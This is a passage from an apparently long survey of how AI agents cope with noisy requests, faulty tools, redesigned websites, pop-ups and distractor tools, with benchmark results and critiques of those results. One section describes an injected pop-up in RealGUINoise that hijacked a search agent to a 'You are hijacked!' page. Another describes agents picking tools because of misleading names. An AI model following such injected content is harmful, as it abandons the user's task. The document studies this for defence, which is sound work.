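Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, found the opposite ranking, with faulty tools doing more harm than messy requests. They studied logs of real conversations between users and agents and defined five kinds of user noise and five kinds of tool noise. Users can be vague, contradict themselves, repeat irrelevant information, drift off topic or probe the limits of what is allowed. Tools can fail, return incomplete, wrong or misleading results, or bury the answer in useless detail.

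Wang and colleagues used a language model to add noise to a request or a tool result. They tuned that model's instructions to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent while leaving the task solvable, then used the same instructions for every agent they tested. The noise is therefore closer to a worst case than a random sample of everyday messages would be. They tested 24 models, some of them both with and without extended reasoning, and ran each task four times. The tasks came from τ²-bench (the successor to τ-bench), VitaBench (deliveries and in-store services, among others) and two sets of search questions, which have no user and so received only tool noise.

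They report an average loss of 20.8%. Averaging the 25 model configurations in their main results gives these success rates:

| Tasks | Clean | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 63.6% | 56.5% | 41.8% |
| VitaBench | 41.4% | 33.5% | 31.8% |
| Search questions | 36.4% | not tested | 29.2% |

On τ²-bench, tool noise lowered scores by about 22 points and user noise by about 7. On VitaBench, the drops were nearly equal, at about 10 and 8 points. Wang and colleagues argue that tool noise does more harm because a model can often use general knowledge to guess what a garbled request means, but it cannot guess the contents of a booking record. That is plausible, but the VitaBench results suggest that the size of the difference depends heavily on the tasks.

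The amount of noise also differs between the two studies. The Princeton harness handles most faults before the agent sees them, whereas Wang and colleagues tuned their noise to cause failures. Neither study shows whether agents are generally more vulnerable to changes in instructions or to faulty tools.

Wang and colleagues' finer comparisons need more caution. They describe contradictory requests as the most harmful user noise and vague ones as fairly mild, but in their detailed retail scores, vagueness did the most harm to every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, fell from 79.5% to 59.8% with vague requests and to 63.6% with contradictory ones. Qwen3-Max's clean score on the delivery tasks is 27.0% in the user-noise results and 47.5% in the tool-noise results, a gap larger than most of the effects under study. On the airline tasks, all 16 models' scores with users who probe the limits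 match their clean scores to the decimal, which would almost never happen in independent runs.

They also conclude that reasoning ability offers little protection against noise, but their main results are more mixed. The configurations with extended reasoning lost a smaller share of their clean score than the others on τ²-bench and VitaBench, but a larger share on the search questions.

### Whether a paraphrase still asks for the same thing

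In all these results, an agent may have failed a reworded task because the rewording changed the task. Rabanser and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve all the original information when rewording, but the only filter they describe afterwards discards versions shorter than ten characters. In one of their printed examples, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase mentions France and asks directly about Paris, so the agent has less to work out. Other paraphrases may have lost a detail and made their tasks harder.

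Flawed paraphrases probably explain only a small part of the results. Every model received the same stored versions, so no agent could have scored well if many of those versions had made their tasks impossible. The most accurate agent on the GAIA page, with 74.7% on clean runs, kept 94% of its success rate. Unless it guessed missing details or gained from easier versions, flawed paraphrases lowered its success rate by at most about 6%. They can hardly explain the drop for the agent that kept only 60%, though that agent may have solved different questions on its clean runs.

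Wang and colleagues required only that the task remain solvable, a weaker condition than Xu and colleagues' second-model check or Shahriyar and colleagues' list of protected facts, both described earlier. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a customer who wants to know the baggage allowance adds that it might be one suitcase or three. The agent can still look up the answer, but the request now contains a guess that was not in the original. Their user-noise scores therefore measure how agents handle messy requests in general, including some that are not equivalent to the originals.

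To check the paraphrases, someone who has not seen the original could state what each version asks for, and the tester could discard any version whose stated goal differs from the original's. For GAIA, five paraphrases of each of 165 questions make 825 short texts, few enough for people to read.

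## Changed layouts and redesigned websites

When an airline redesigns its booking page, the customer's request stays the same, but the agent has to find familiar controls in new places. Its success depends partly on what it reads and how it tells the browser where to click.

### How an agent reads and uses a page

A web page arrives as HTML, code that lists the page's text, buttons and form fields and gives many of them an identifier. The browser uses this code to draw the page and to build an accessibility tree, a shorter outline that screen readers for blind people use. The button that confirms a flight change might appear there as "button, Confirm change". An agent can work from the HTML, the accessibility tree, a screenshot or some combination. Some harnesses also draw a numbered box around each clickable element in the screenshot, a method called set-of-marks.

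An agent can act by giving screen coordinates, such as a click 640 pixels from the left edge and 410 from the top, or by naming an element, such as number 14, which the harness then finds. Either way, the agent first has to work out which element the instruction refers to, a step researchers call grounding.

| What the agent works from | Changes that can mislead it | Changes that should matter little |
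|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and coordinates | Moved, shrunken or restyled controls | New identifiers in the code |
| Screenshot with numbered boxes | Crowded pages, or controls whose purpose is hard to see | Small shifts in position |
| HTML and named elements | Rewritten code, hidden or duplicate elements | New colours and fonts |
| Accessibility tree and named elements | Missing or altered labels | New colours and fonts, most changes of position |

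An agent that rereads the page before every step can adjust to a new identifier, unlike a saved script that contains the old one. A redesign that adds a step or hides the search field behind an icon can affect every kind of agent.

### The same tasks on six generations of a website

In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled on archived pages from different eras of web design. Some of the early versions have the search box at the bottom of the page, or long articles without a table of contents. Version 5 resembles a current commercial site, and version 6 is plainer. The content and the 231 goals are the same in every version, so any difference in success comes from the design or chance. Ishmam and Marino kept 128 goals for training and ran each agent three times on the other 103. People solved 97.1% of the test tasks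 in every version.

The table shows the success rates (%) of two models that can read both images and text.

| Model and input | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, numbered screenshot | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
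| Gemma-3 12B, HTML | 13.3 | 12.6 | 14.6 | 18.4 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B, numbered screenshot | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B, plain screenshot | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 8.1 |

Qwen's scores on its best and worst website versions were 18.8 points apart with numbered screenshots and 7.4 points apart with HTML. Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents are more robust when they read text, probably because the look of websites has changed more than their code. Gemma's results support this less clearly. Its gap was about 7 points with both inputs, which was half of its best score with numbered screenshots and about a third with HTML. With plain screenshots, Gemma's scores were steady across versions, but it rarely succeeded.

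Some of the smaller gaps may be chance. If an agent's true success rate were 25% on every version, its best and worst results over six versions would still differ by about 6 points on average, assuming all 309 runs per version were independent. That assumption somewhat overstates the noise, since every version uses the same goals. Still, most of the gaps for text are near 6 points, while Qwen's 18.8-point gap is much larger.

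Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples, can make an agent more dependent on one design. These are the results for Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model that read the accessibility tree:

| Versions used in training | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
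| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

After training on version 1 alone, the model did about as well as before on version 1 but only half as well on version 5. Training on five versions improved its results on all five and on version 6, which it was not trained on.

The content of the training examples also mattered. For each task, a person refined a written plan on one version of the site, and a "teacher" agent then followed that plan on every version. The model learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning, plans and notes as well as its actions. After training on all six versions, Qwen-3 4B scored 37.7% overall with these full examples. When it learned only the actions, it scored 18.5%, slightly below its untrained 20.4%.

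Training on five versions also gives the model about five times as many examples as training on one. Ishmam and Marino found that success rose roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so part of the gain may come from having more examples rather than more varied ones. Not every model improved. A variant of Qwen-3 4B that reasons at length before acting scored 29.5% on version 6 without training and 27.9% after training on the other five.

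### Finding one element after a change of zoom or style

An agent can fail a whole task because it misreads the page or because it plans badly. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested only grounding, the ability to find the right element on the page. They took 390 steps from recorded web tasks and gave a model one screenshot and one instruction for each. The model succeeded if its click landed inside the target element.

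They then made three altered versions of each page, one with the browser zoom reduced to 70%, one with smaller text, and one with a new style and shuffled buttons. Each page came with direct instructions, which name the target ("Click on 'Submit' button"), and position-based instructions, which describe where it is ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). They reviewed the pages by hand and kept only steps whose target was correct and unambiguous in the original and all three altered versions. The three models they tested all descend from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so differences between them come from later training.

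| Success rate (%) | Qwen2.5-VL | UI-TARS-1.5 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction, original page | 86.9 | 91.0 | 92.8 |
| Direct instruction, 70% zoom | 83.6 | 84.9 | 89.2 |
| Position-based instruction, original page | 45.0 | 35.0 | 65.8 |
| Position-based instruction, 70% zoom | 40.1 | 29.6 | 57.8 |

Zooming the page to 70% lowered scores by 3–8 points. Wang, Sikka and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions at a fixed scale, and in some failures the model clicked where the target had been on the original page. But the zoom also shrinks each target to about half its area, which may explain some of the drop.

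Position-based instructions lowered accuracy far more, by 27–56 points on the unaltered pages. UI-TARS-1.5 scores 89.7% on ScreenSpot-v2, a standard grounding test, but found only 35.0% of targets when the instructions identified them by position. When it reasoned in writing before clicking, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of instruction narrowed from 63.3 to 48.7 points, so at least some of the information it needed was visible in the image. This weakness matters when a redesign replaces a button's label with an icon, because the agent may then have to find the button by what surrounds it.

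Restyling the page barely changed the average scores. With position-based instructions, the changes for the three models ranged from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 1.0. Yet restyling changed the outcome of 19–22% of steps, from success to failure or the reverse. For GTA1, that is about 84 of the 390 steps, split almost equally between gains and losses. An operator comparing only the averages would miss the roughly 40 steps that had stopped working.

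It is less certain how much of this instability comes from the new style. Shrinking the text alone flipped 14–17% of the same outcomes, so the larger change of style added only about 5 percentage points. Across all models and both kinds of instruction, restyling made 378 of 4,680 outcomes worse and 320 better, a net loss of 1.2 points. Only one of the twelve separate comparisons for style was significant, compared with nine of twelve for zoom.

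Wang, Sikka and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training UI-TARS-1.5 on altered pages. The idea comes from domain randomization in robotics, where training in many varied simulations prepares a robot for the real world. No mixture of 6,500 altered examples improved the average result, and 25,000 made it worse. With direct instructions at 70% zoom, for example, success fell from 85.3% to 77.2%. Training on 25,000 examples from existing datasets of real pages also lowered the scores, so the researchers blame the training method more than the altered pages.

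Their method adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters. Ishmam and Marino likewise found that this kind of light fine-tuning did much worse than retraining the full model. The negative result is therefore weak evidence against training on varied pages in general.

### Whole tasks on altered screens

In *StressWeb*, eight models worked on 149 tasks across ten generated websites and received both screenshots and HTML. The score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly. The average score across the models fell from 53.9% on clean pages to 45.8% when the researchers moved, resized and rotated elements. It fell to 49.9% when they broke up the text in the HTML and added hidden decoy elements. The drop from the layout changes ranged from 4.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13.4 for Claude Opus 4.5.

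Changing how the page behaved hurt performance much more. When researchers made some buttons respond only to a double click, agents averaged 31.3% with a written notice on the page and 26.2% without one. People passed every checkpoint in both conditions and needed less than one extra step on average. These results suggest that agents find it harder to change a habit than to find a moved button, although redesigns rarely require a double click.

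*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents more strictly, using five versions of each of 20 tasks: the original, a Chinese translation, a rewording in English, a dark theme and a tablet held sideways. An agent counts as stable on a task only if it completes all five. Even the strongest agents had near-zero success on this measure.

That result is hard to attribute to layout. An agent that completed each variant half the time, independently, would complete all five for only 3% of tasks, even if none of the changes affected it. Two of the four changes were to the request's wording or language. The agents also did poorly on the benchmark's ordinary tasks, scoring around 50 points lower on average than on the older AndroidWorld test. With only 20 tasks, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate as high as 14%. Scoring the dark theme and the tablet layout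 separately, and comparing each with a repeated run on the original, would isolate the effect of the design.

Screens also differ between people who use the same version of an app, because each sees their own orders, messages and recommendations. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, filled mobile apps with content for different user profiles without changing the apps' structure. The six agents they tested completed 48–54% of tasks on average, but completed the same task for every user in only 17–26% of cases. Once an agent reached the screen needed for a step, its completion rate for that step was 7–15 percentage points lower if the screen held personal content. A common error was selecting the wrong item.

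Part of the gap between users is probably ordinary variation between runs, since an agent that succeeds half the time will often fail for at least one user. The comparison between screens has another problem, because picking one post from a personal feed may be harder than tapping a menu button that everyone sees. In the training results, standard fine-tuning raised one model's average success rate from 47.5% to 55.1% but lowered the share of tasks it completed for every user from 22.5% to 20.0%. Adding a reward based on differences between users raised both figures, to 64.5% and 27.5%.

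### Saved scripts and fresh reasoning

For a recurring task, a model can write a reusable program from a few successful runs, so that an agent doesn't have to reason afresh on each page. Ming, Xu and colleagues (2026) produced such programs for phone, desktop and web tasks in *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?*. Each program needs one model call to pick out details such as a name or date, and the rest runs as ordinary code. Each use saved at least 94% of the agent's cost, so a successful compilation paid for itself after roughly 1 to 16 uses. The programs were also more reliable on unchanged screens, succeeding in 178 of 180 matched phone tasks, against 157 for the agents.

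Ming and colleagues then changed the phone's text size, reduced its display scale, switched its language to French and turned on a dark theme. They counted only tasks that a program had completed on the unaltered phone. Programs written by the GLM and DeepSeek models never failed under these changes, and those written by Qwen failed in 10% of cases. Interruptions, such as a notification or a permission dialog, made GLM's programs fail in 84% of cases, DeepSeek's in 100% and Qwen's in 83%.

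The difference makes sense if a program finds its targets in the accessibility tree, where a dark theme changes nothing. An interruption puts something unexpected on the screen, and a fixed sequence of steps has no instruction for handling it. The results come from few programs, though. DeepSeek had only one verified phone program, so its 0% and 100% both come from that program. The test also didn't run any agents under the same changes, so it doesn't show how much better an agent reasoning afresh would have done.

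Depending on the model that wrote the program, 13–42% of the failures left the task in a wrong state without raising an error, so a system that calls in an agent only after an error would have missed them. One program for adding contacts had completed all 30 of its earlier tasks. On a rebuilt copy of the phone, the on-screen keyboard stayed open and hid the phone-number field, and the program typed the number into the phone-type field instead. It failed all five tasks until someone added an instruction to close the keyboard.

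El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026), in *SKILL.nb*, store each step of a task as code, with plain-language instructions and checks that run before and after it. If a check fails, the agent follows the instructions for that step instead of the code. They had the system learn procedures on version 15.7 of GitLab, a website where programmers manage code, and reuse them unchanged on versions 16.11 and 18.9. They compared the results with a fresh start on each newer version.

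Reusing the old procedures lowered the score by 1.7 points on version 16.11 and raised it by 0.6 on version 18.9, so they worked about as well as new ones. Other systems that reused old experience lost 10.6–14.4 points. They store that experience as advice in the model's prompt, not as code. Even a model that reads the current page can therefore do worse after a redesign if its notes describe the old page.

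How a script identifies an element should also matter. In *SCAFFOLD*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) shuffled the identifiers in web pages on every load without changing what the pages did. An earlier system whose saved skills contain the identifiers lost 4.4 points (29.1% to 24.7%). Their own system, which looks for an element by its meaning, such as "the search input", lost 2.1 points (42.7% to 40.6%). They credit the smaller loss to both the search by meaning and a check after each skill that can trigger a retry.

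But a random delay before each action, which does not involve identifiers, produced almost the same gap, with losses of 3.8 and 1.8 points. The advantage may therefore come more from the checks and retries, or from a generally stronger system, than from how it finds elements.

### Synthetic edits and real redesigns

Most of these tests use artificial changes rather than real redesigns. *StressWeb*, for example, rotates buttons, which real websites rarely do, and a script that shuffles buttons may produce a page that a designer would reject. Such changes could make agents look more fragile than they are. The tests could also miss weaknesses, because a real redesign often changes labels, menus and the order of steps together, while a controlled test usually changes one thing at a time.

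The human results partly answer this objection. People did as well on the altered pages as on the clean ones in *StressWeb*, and equally well on all six versions of the sites that Ishmam and Marino built. So the changes did not make the tasks unreasonable, but the results do not show that agents would encounter such changes often.

Archived designs are more realistic, but Ishmam and Marino compare eras of web design, and a company usually moves from one version to the next. Scores fell less over these smaller steps. After training on version 1, Qwen-3 4B scored 3.9 points lower on version 2 than on version 1, and the untrained model dropped by nearly as much (3.6 points). Specialising in one design had a clear downside only on more distant versions. Version 5 of their shop also includes pop-up advertisements, so its results do not reflect the permanent design alone.

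Park and colleagues also ran their six agents on screens recorded from 83 people's real phone use. Success was 4.9 points lower on average on screens that contained elements specific to one user, which is consistent with the synthetic tests. Those screens also involved different tasks, so the difference cannot be attributed to personal content alone. Tests on live websites would be more realistic but less controlled, because the sites change without notice and a tester cannot repeat the run.

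Successive releases of open-source software contain changes made by real designers, and a tester can install each release and repeat the same tasks on it. The GitLab experiment did this, and systems with outdated notes lost 10.6–14.4 points. This is the best evidence here that ordinary redesigns can hurt agents, but the experiment covers only one application and measures how much reusing old experience hurts performance. An agent with no notes might lose less, or might struggle with the new design for other reasons.

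## Pop-ups, corrupted screens and irrelevant content

While a redesign changes a page permanently, other changes last a few seconds or add clutter that a human customer would hardly notice, such as a cookie banner, an incoming phone call or a hotel advertisement beside the flights. The task remains solvable, but the agent has to work from a worse observation.

An observation can get worse in two ways while the answer stays available. First, it can obscure information the agent needs, for example when a flight search page loads slowly or shows departure times in pale grey on white. The agent should then wait, scroll or reload. Second, it can contain irrelevant material, which researchers call a distractor, such as an advertisement, a leftover file or a tool for renting cars. The agent should ignore this material. A pop-up combines both problems because it covers the flight list and adds buttons.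 The agent cannot ignore it and has to find the button that closes it before returning to the task.

Pop-ups also appear to do more damage than screens that only hide things. *PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) added disturbances to a set of recorded Android tasks. Pop-ups and notifications lowered success by more than 20 points on average, while black screens and freezes lowered it by about 10. The added buttons may explain the difference, but so may the fact that a black screen often clears if the agent waits, while a pop-up usually stays until the agent makes a choice. Success stayed above 91% on tasks of fewer than five steps and fell to about 50% on tasks of more than fifteen. Longer tasks give any kind of error more chances to occur, so the decline alone does not show that disturbances do more harm in long tasks.

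Kang and colleagues built an agent that predicts the layout of the next screen before it acts and applies simple rules to the prediction. The rules classify a box that covers several controls as a pop-up, a screen with almost no controls as blank, and an unchanged screen as frozen. The agent also stores remedies that worked before. The researchers tested it on 1,160 phone tasks, each with a clean run and two disturbed replays, and it beat the strongest rival by 22.4 points under strong disturbance. They built the benchmark themselves and trained the layout predictor partly on its data, so the result needs confirmation on someone else's tasks.

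### Seven agents on noisy screens

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, tested a much wider range of disturbances. They saved copies of real websites, including Amazon and the BBC, and wrote 172 tasks for them, plus 35 tasks in five Android apps. They then changed the pages' code or rebuilt the apps to add 42 kinds of noise in four groups:

- **Visual noise** changes how the interface looks, for example with banners, overlaid videos or tiny text.
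- **Temporal noise** covers delays and interruptions, such as an incoming call.
- **Behavioural noise** makes controls respond in unexpected ways.
- **Logical noise** adds misleading or contradictory content.

Five agents worked on web tasks and two on phone tasks. Six of the seven ran on GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Claude Computer Use, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents attempted each task three times on clean screens and three times on noisy ones, with at most ten steps per attempt. A task counted as solved if at least one of the three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.5 also judged the attempts, and on a sample of tasks it agreed with human judges 94% of the time.

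All seven agents did worse with noise, with relative losses ranging from 13.8% to 78.6%. The success rate of Self-Operating Computer, the strongest web agent, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and WebVoyager's fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. Both phone agents solved 14 of 35 tasks (40.0%) on clean screens. With noise, Mobile-Agent-E solved 9 (25.7%) and AppAgent solved 3 (8.6%).

Counting the best of three attempts probably makes these losses look smaller than they would be for a user who gets only one attempt, such as a customer asking to change a flight. Suppose noise lowers an agent's chance of success on a single attempt from 60% to 40%, a relative loss of a third. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts falls from 94% to 78%, a relative loss of 16%.

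Changes in timing did the most damage, with a relative loss of 35.3%, followed by logical noise at 26.7%, behavioural noise at 23.1% and visual noise at 16.0%. A greyscale blur caused almost no loss, but neither phone agent finished any task interrupted by an incoming call or a notification banner, even in three attempts. Ming and colleagues' saved programs also failed most often on interruptions, so reasoning afresh at every step did not solve that problem here. Results for a single kind of noise are based on only four or five tasks on average, so the four group figures are more reliable.

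Added content can mislead an agent even when the agent can still see what it needs. In one search task, the agent read the answer, 100 calories, from Google's results on the clean page. On the noisy page, it typed the query into an injected search pop-up, ended up on a page with the words "You are hijacked!" and finished without an answer.

The judge counted reaching a hijack page as unsafe. Claude Computer Use avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of its clean runs but only 78.6% of its noisy ones, and AppAgent fell from 100% to 54.3%. The clean runs had no hijack page to reach, so part of the drop comes from adding the hazard. The scores measure how often agents fell for it, but they aren't evidence that noise made agents more careless elsewhere.

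Wu and colleagues also counted how many steps they had to add, remove or replace to turn a clean run into the noisy one, and divided that count by the length of the clean run. Even when both runs succeeded, the average was 0.81, which suggests that most of the steps had changed. They did not compare pairs of clean runs, which would probably also differ somewhat.

### Why page structure did not protect Browser-Use

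With visual noise, Browser-Use lost 41.4% of its clean score, while Claude Computer Use lost 6.6%. Browser-Use reads both a page's code and a screenshot, whereas Claude Computer Use sees only the screenshot, so in principle Browser-Use should have been less affected.

| Agent | What it observes | How it selects a target | Relative loss under visual noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Text returned by its tools | Through its tools | 6.2% |
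| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | Screen coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | Screen coordinates | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E (phone) | Screenshot, recognised text and icons | Screen coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Labelled screenshot and element text | Named element | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot and page code | Named element | 41.4% |
| AppAgent (phone) | Labelled screenshot and layout file | Named element | 62.5% |

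Wu and colleagues suggest that page structure helps an agent only when it matches what is on the screen and what a click will do. One of their disturbances covers the page with a transparent frame that intercepts clicks. The code still lists the "Confirm change" button underneath, so an agent can correctly identify the button but click the frame instead. The researchers also added the web noise by editing the page's code, so an agent that reads the code may encounter the pop-up there as well as on the screen.

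This explanation is compatible with the steadier results for text input on redesigned sites in Ishmam and Marino's experiment. A redesign gives the agent new code that correctly describes the new page, whereas an overlay can leave an outdated description in place.

The agents that click on coordinates lost 7–13%, compared with 20–63% for those that pick a named element. Wu and colleagues call this association exploratory because the seven agents differ in several ways at once, including what they observe, how they act and how they organise their steps. Claude Computer Use also runs on a different model, and two of the agents work on phones. OpenManus had the smallest loss even though it received no screenshots in this test, so the pattern is not simply that agents that see the screen lose less.

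The phone results are also based on very few tasks. Judging by the percentages, each phone agent solved eight of the visual-noise tasks on clean screens. With noise, Mobile-Agent-E solved seven and AppAgent solved three. A better-controlled test would change only what a single agent observes.

### Interruptions during live tasks

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made almost exactly that comparison for two models in *D-GARA*, which tests how agents handle interruptions on a live Android system. The benchmark, first released in November 2025, has 152 tasks in eight widely used apps, including Amazon and Google Maps. When certain words appear on the screen, the software crashes the app or shows a dialog, such as a low-battery warning, a lost Wi-Fi notice, a permission request or an update prompt. The agent's response affects what happens next. In a map app, for example, accepting a location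 request opens the settings page, and refusing it closes the app.

The five models lost an average of 17.5 percentage points, or about 27% of their clean scores. Chen and colleagues also report the share of tasks solved without an interruption that each model still solved with one. Together, these figures reveal how many tasks changed in each direction:

| Model | Solved without interruption | Solved with interruption | Lost | Gained |
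|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 104 | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 105 | 92 | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 70 | 49 | 14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 | 60 | 40 | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 | 41 | 55 | 5 |

When interrupted, GPT-4o solved only two-thirds of the tasks it had solved without an interruption, but it also solved 22 of the 47 it had failed. An update prompt is unlikely to have helped with 22 tasks, so much of the change in both directions is probably ordinary variation between runs. By McNemar's test, the loss is not significant for GPT-4o (test statistic 2.96) but clearly is for AgentCPM-GUI (41.7). Interruptions clearly harm some of these models, but the share of solved tasks that a model still solves when interrupted exaggerates the harm for all of them.

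Agents did much worse when a dialog had no easy way out. Many dialogs offered one, such as "Close" beside "Install Now", and agents usually took it. Of the tasks it solved without pop-ups, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still solved 96% when the dialog had two buttons, but 41% when it had only the more demanding one. AgentCPM-GUI fell from 82% to 9%. With one button, the agent has to finish the installation and find its way back, which also makes the task longer. Still, the result suggests that a score on easily dismissed pop-ups is a poor guide to how an agent handles a dialog that it has to act on.

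An agent can also recover from an interruption and then fail because its memory no longer matches the screen. In one run, GPT-4o noticed that an app had crashed, reopened it and returned to the search page. Its record of earlier actions included typing the search term, so it pressed the search button without typing the term again. But the crash had cleared the term, and the box now held a keyword the app recommended.

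Chen and colleagues tested two of the models with screenshots only, and again with the exact positions of elements from the app's layout file. With the layout file, interruptions lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 80.3% to 68.4%, a relative loss of 15%. With screenshots only, its success rate fell from 45.3% to 41.3%, a relative loss of 9%. AgentCPM-GUI's relative losses were 55% with the file and 65% without it. The file raised every success rate, but it increased the relative loss for Gemini 2.5 Flash and reduced it for AgentCPM-GUI. This supports Wu and colleagues' caution about treating any single kind of input as more robust.

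*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, June 2025) reported steeper drops, using recorded screenshots instead of live apps. Its 5,318 tasks come from people's ordinary use of websites and desktop programs, and 200 of them contain an anomaly such as an advertisement, a cookie dialog, a login page or a page that does not load. UI-TARS completed 21.6% of normal tasks and 4.7% of those with an anomaly, while CogAgent fell from 14.4% to 2.1%. Three general-purpose models scored close to zero on both.

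These figures cannot isolate the effect of an anomaly because the normal and abnormal tasks were different. An agent also passed only if every action matched a single recorded solution, so a sensible detour counted as failure. Some anomalies also change what the agent should do. An agent that meets a CAPTCHA should ask a human for help, which is a different skill from closing an advertisement.

Two benchmarks from 2026 cover desktop computers. AgentHijack, by Sun and colleagues, adds common corruptions to tasks on a live desktop. Wu and colleagues count nine types of corruption in it and note that it measures task completion but not safety.

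*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces OSWorld-Noisy, which is built from an existing set of 300 desktop tasks and imitates a second person using the same computer. While the agent works, the simulated person may take notes in another window, a notification may appear, or a window may partly cover the one the agent needs. An interruption cannot type into windows it did not open or touch files that the grader checks, and the agent must be able to recover from it within a few actions. These rules make it much easier to trust that each task is still solvable.

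The interruptions had little effect on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate screens. It solved 68 tasks (22.7%) on the quiet desktop and 61 (20.3%) on the noisy one. By McNemar's test, this net loss of seven tasks is significant only if fewer than 13 tasks changed outcome in total. Each task had only one interruption. A task also counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, so single-run failures are even less visible than in a best-of-three score. The small loss therefore does not contradict the larger losses on phones.

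### Tools the agent does not need

Distractors can also appear in the list of tools. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models on 199 requests, each with a known correct tool call, and then on 3,522 altered versions. Each of the 22 kinds of change matches a failure documented in published research or in public bug reports for agent-building software. Most of the models were small, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two were the team's own, trained on altered examples. OpenAI's o4-mini was the only closed commercial model.

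The models got an average of 66% of the clean requests right. The losses below are in percentage points:

| Change | Kinds | Average loss | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, reworded requests and reworded tool descriptions | 4 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| An added tool with the same name or a similar function | 6 | 15 | −1 to 20 |
| Misleading names, descriptions or claims about cost and speed | 6 | 41 | 32 to 51 |
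| An error in response to the first tool call | 6 | 29 | 17 to 58 |

Each model's loss has a margin of error of about seven points, so the effect of typos and rewording is too small to distinguish from zero for any single model. With misleading tool information, the average model got about 25% correct. A common mistake was choosing a tool whose name suggested it was cheap or fast, such as one ending in "_Fast", even when its description listed a higher cost.

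Part of the 41-point loss may come from the design of the test. Some of the changes attach a misleading description to the correct tool, so a model that trusts the description has reason to choose another tool. These changes test how much a model trusts descriptions, and it is debatable whether the altered request still has a fair solution. The clean score also covers all 199 requests, while the changes to tool lists and tool information leave out one of the five sources of requests and, by the paper's counts, cover only about 128 requests each. If the missing requests were easier or harder than the rest, the losses in the second and third rows are too high or too low.

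Duplicate names are a simpler case. Suppose the rebooking agent is connected to an airline's server and a hotel's server, and both offer a tool called "change_booking":

| Tool | Description | Details it requires |
|---|---|---|
| change_booking (airline) | Moves a reservation to another flight | Reservation number, new flight number |
| change_booking (hotel) | None | Room number, new date |

The agent can still call the right tool, because only the airline's tool asks for a flight number. In one of Zhou and colleagues' five same-name tests, the added tool likewise has no description and the wrong details. In other versions, it has the correct description or a swapped one, which makes the tools harder to tell apart.

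In a real system, the software may fail before the model chooses a tool. Zhou and colleagues cite a bug report in which two MCP servers registered tools with the same name and OpenAI's library for building agents froze. A better model cannot fix this, but a harness can avoid it by adding the server's name to each tool's name, so that the agent sees "airline_change_booking" and "hotel_change_booking".

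One large model, MUA-RL-32B, did about as well with the added tools as without them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra tools sometimes help a model identify what the right tool is for. The missing source of requests could also explain the result.

Unneeded tools probably do less harm than tools with confusing names. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the loss from added tools to the same-name tests, which fits the small losses that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor measured after adding related tools. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) had also used distractor tools and tested whether a model calls tools in the right order.

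Each of Zhou and colleagues' changes adds only one unneeded tool, but an agent connected to several servers may have dozens. To measure the effect of their number, a tester could keep the request and the correct tool the same and add 5, 20 and then 80 unneeded tools, shuffling the order each time in case the correct tool's position matters.

The same method works for leftover files in a folder or irrelevant text on a page, but it also requires checking that the answer still reaches the model. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and some harnesses shorten long results before passing them on. If the added text pushes the flight times out of what the model receives, the test no longer measures how well the model handles distractions.

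## Tool errors, timeouts and rate limits

A failing tool can stop an agent. When the rebooking agent asks for Saturday's flights, the airline's server may answer too late, refuse the request or send an incomplete reply. Failures like these, which the agent can see, are called explicit faults. How the agent should respond depends on what went wrong and how long the problem will last, and error messages often leave one of these unclear.

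### Kinds of fault and sensible responses

Engineers sort faults by persistence. A transient fault clears by itself, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a permanent one recurs on every call until someone fixes the cause. A permanent fault can still be quick to fix, since an administrator can replace an expired access key in a minute.

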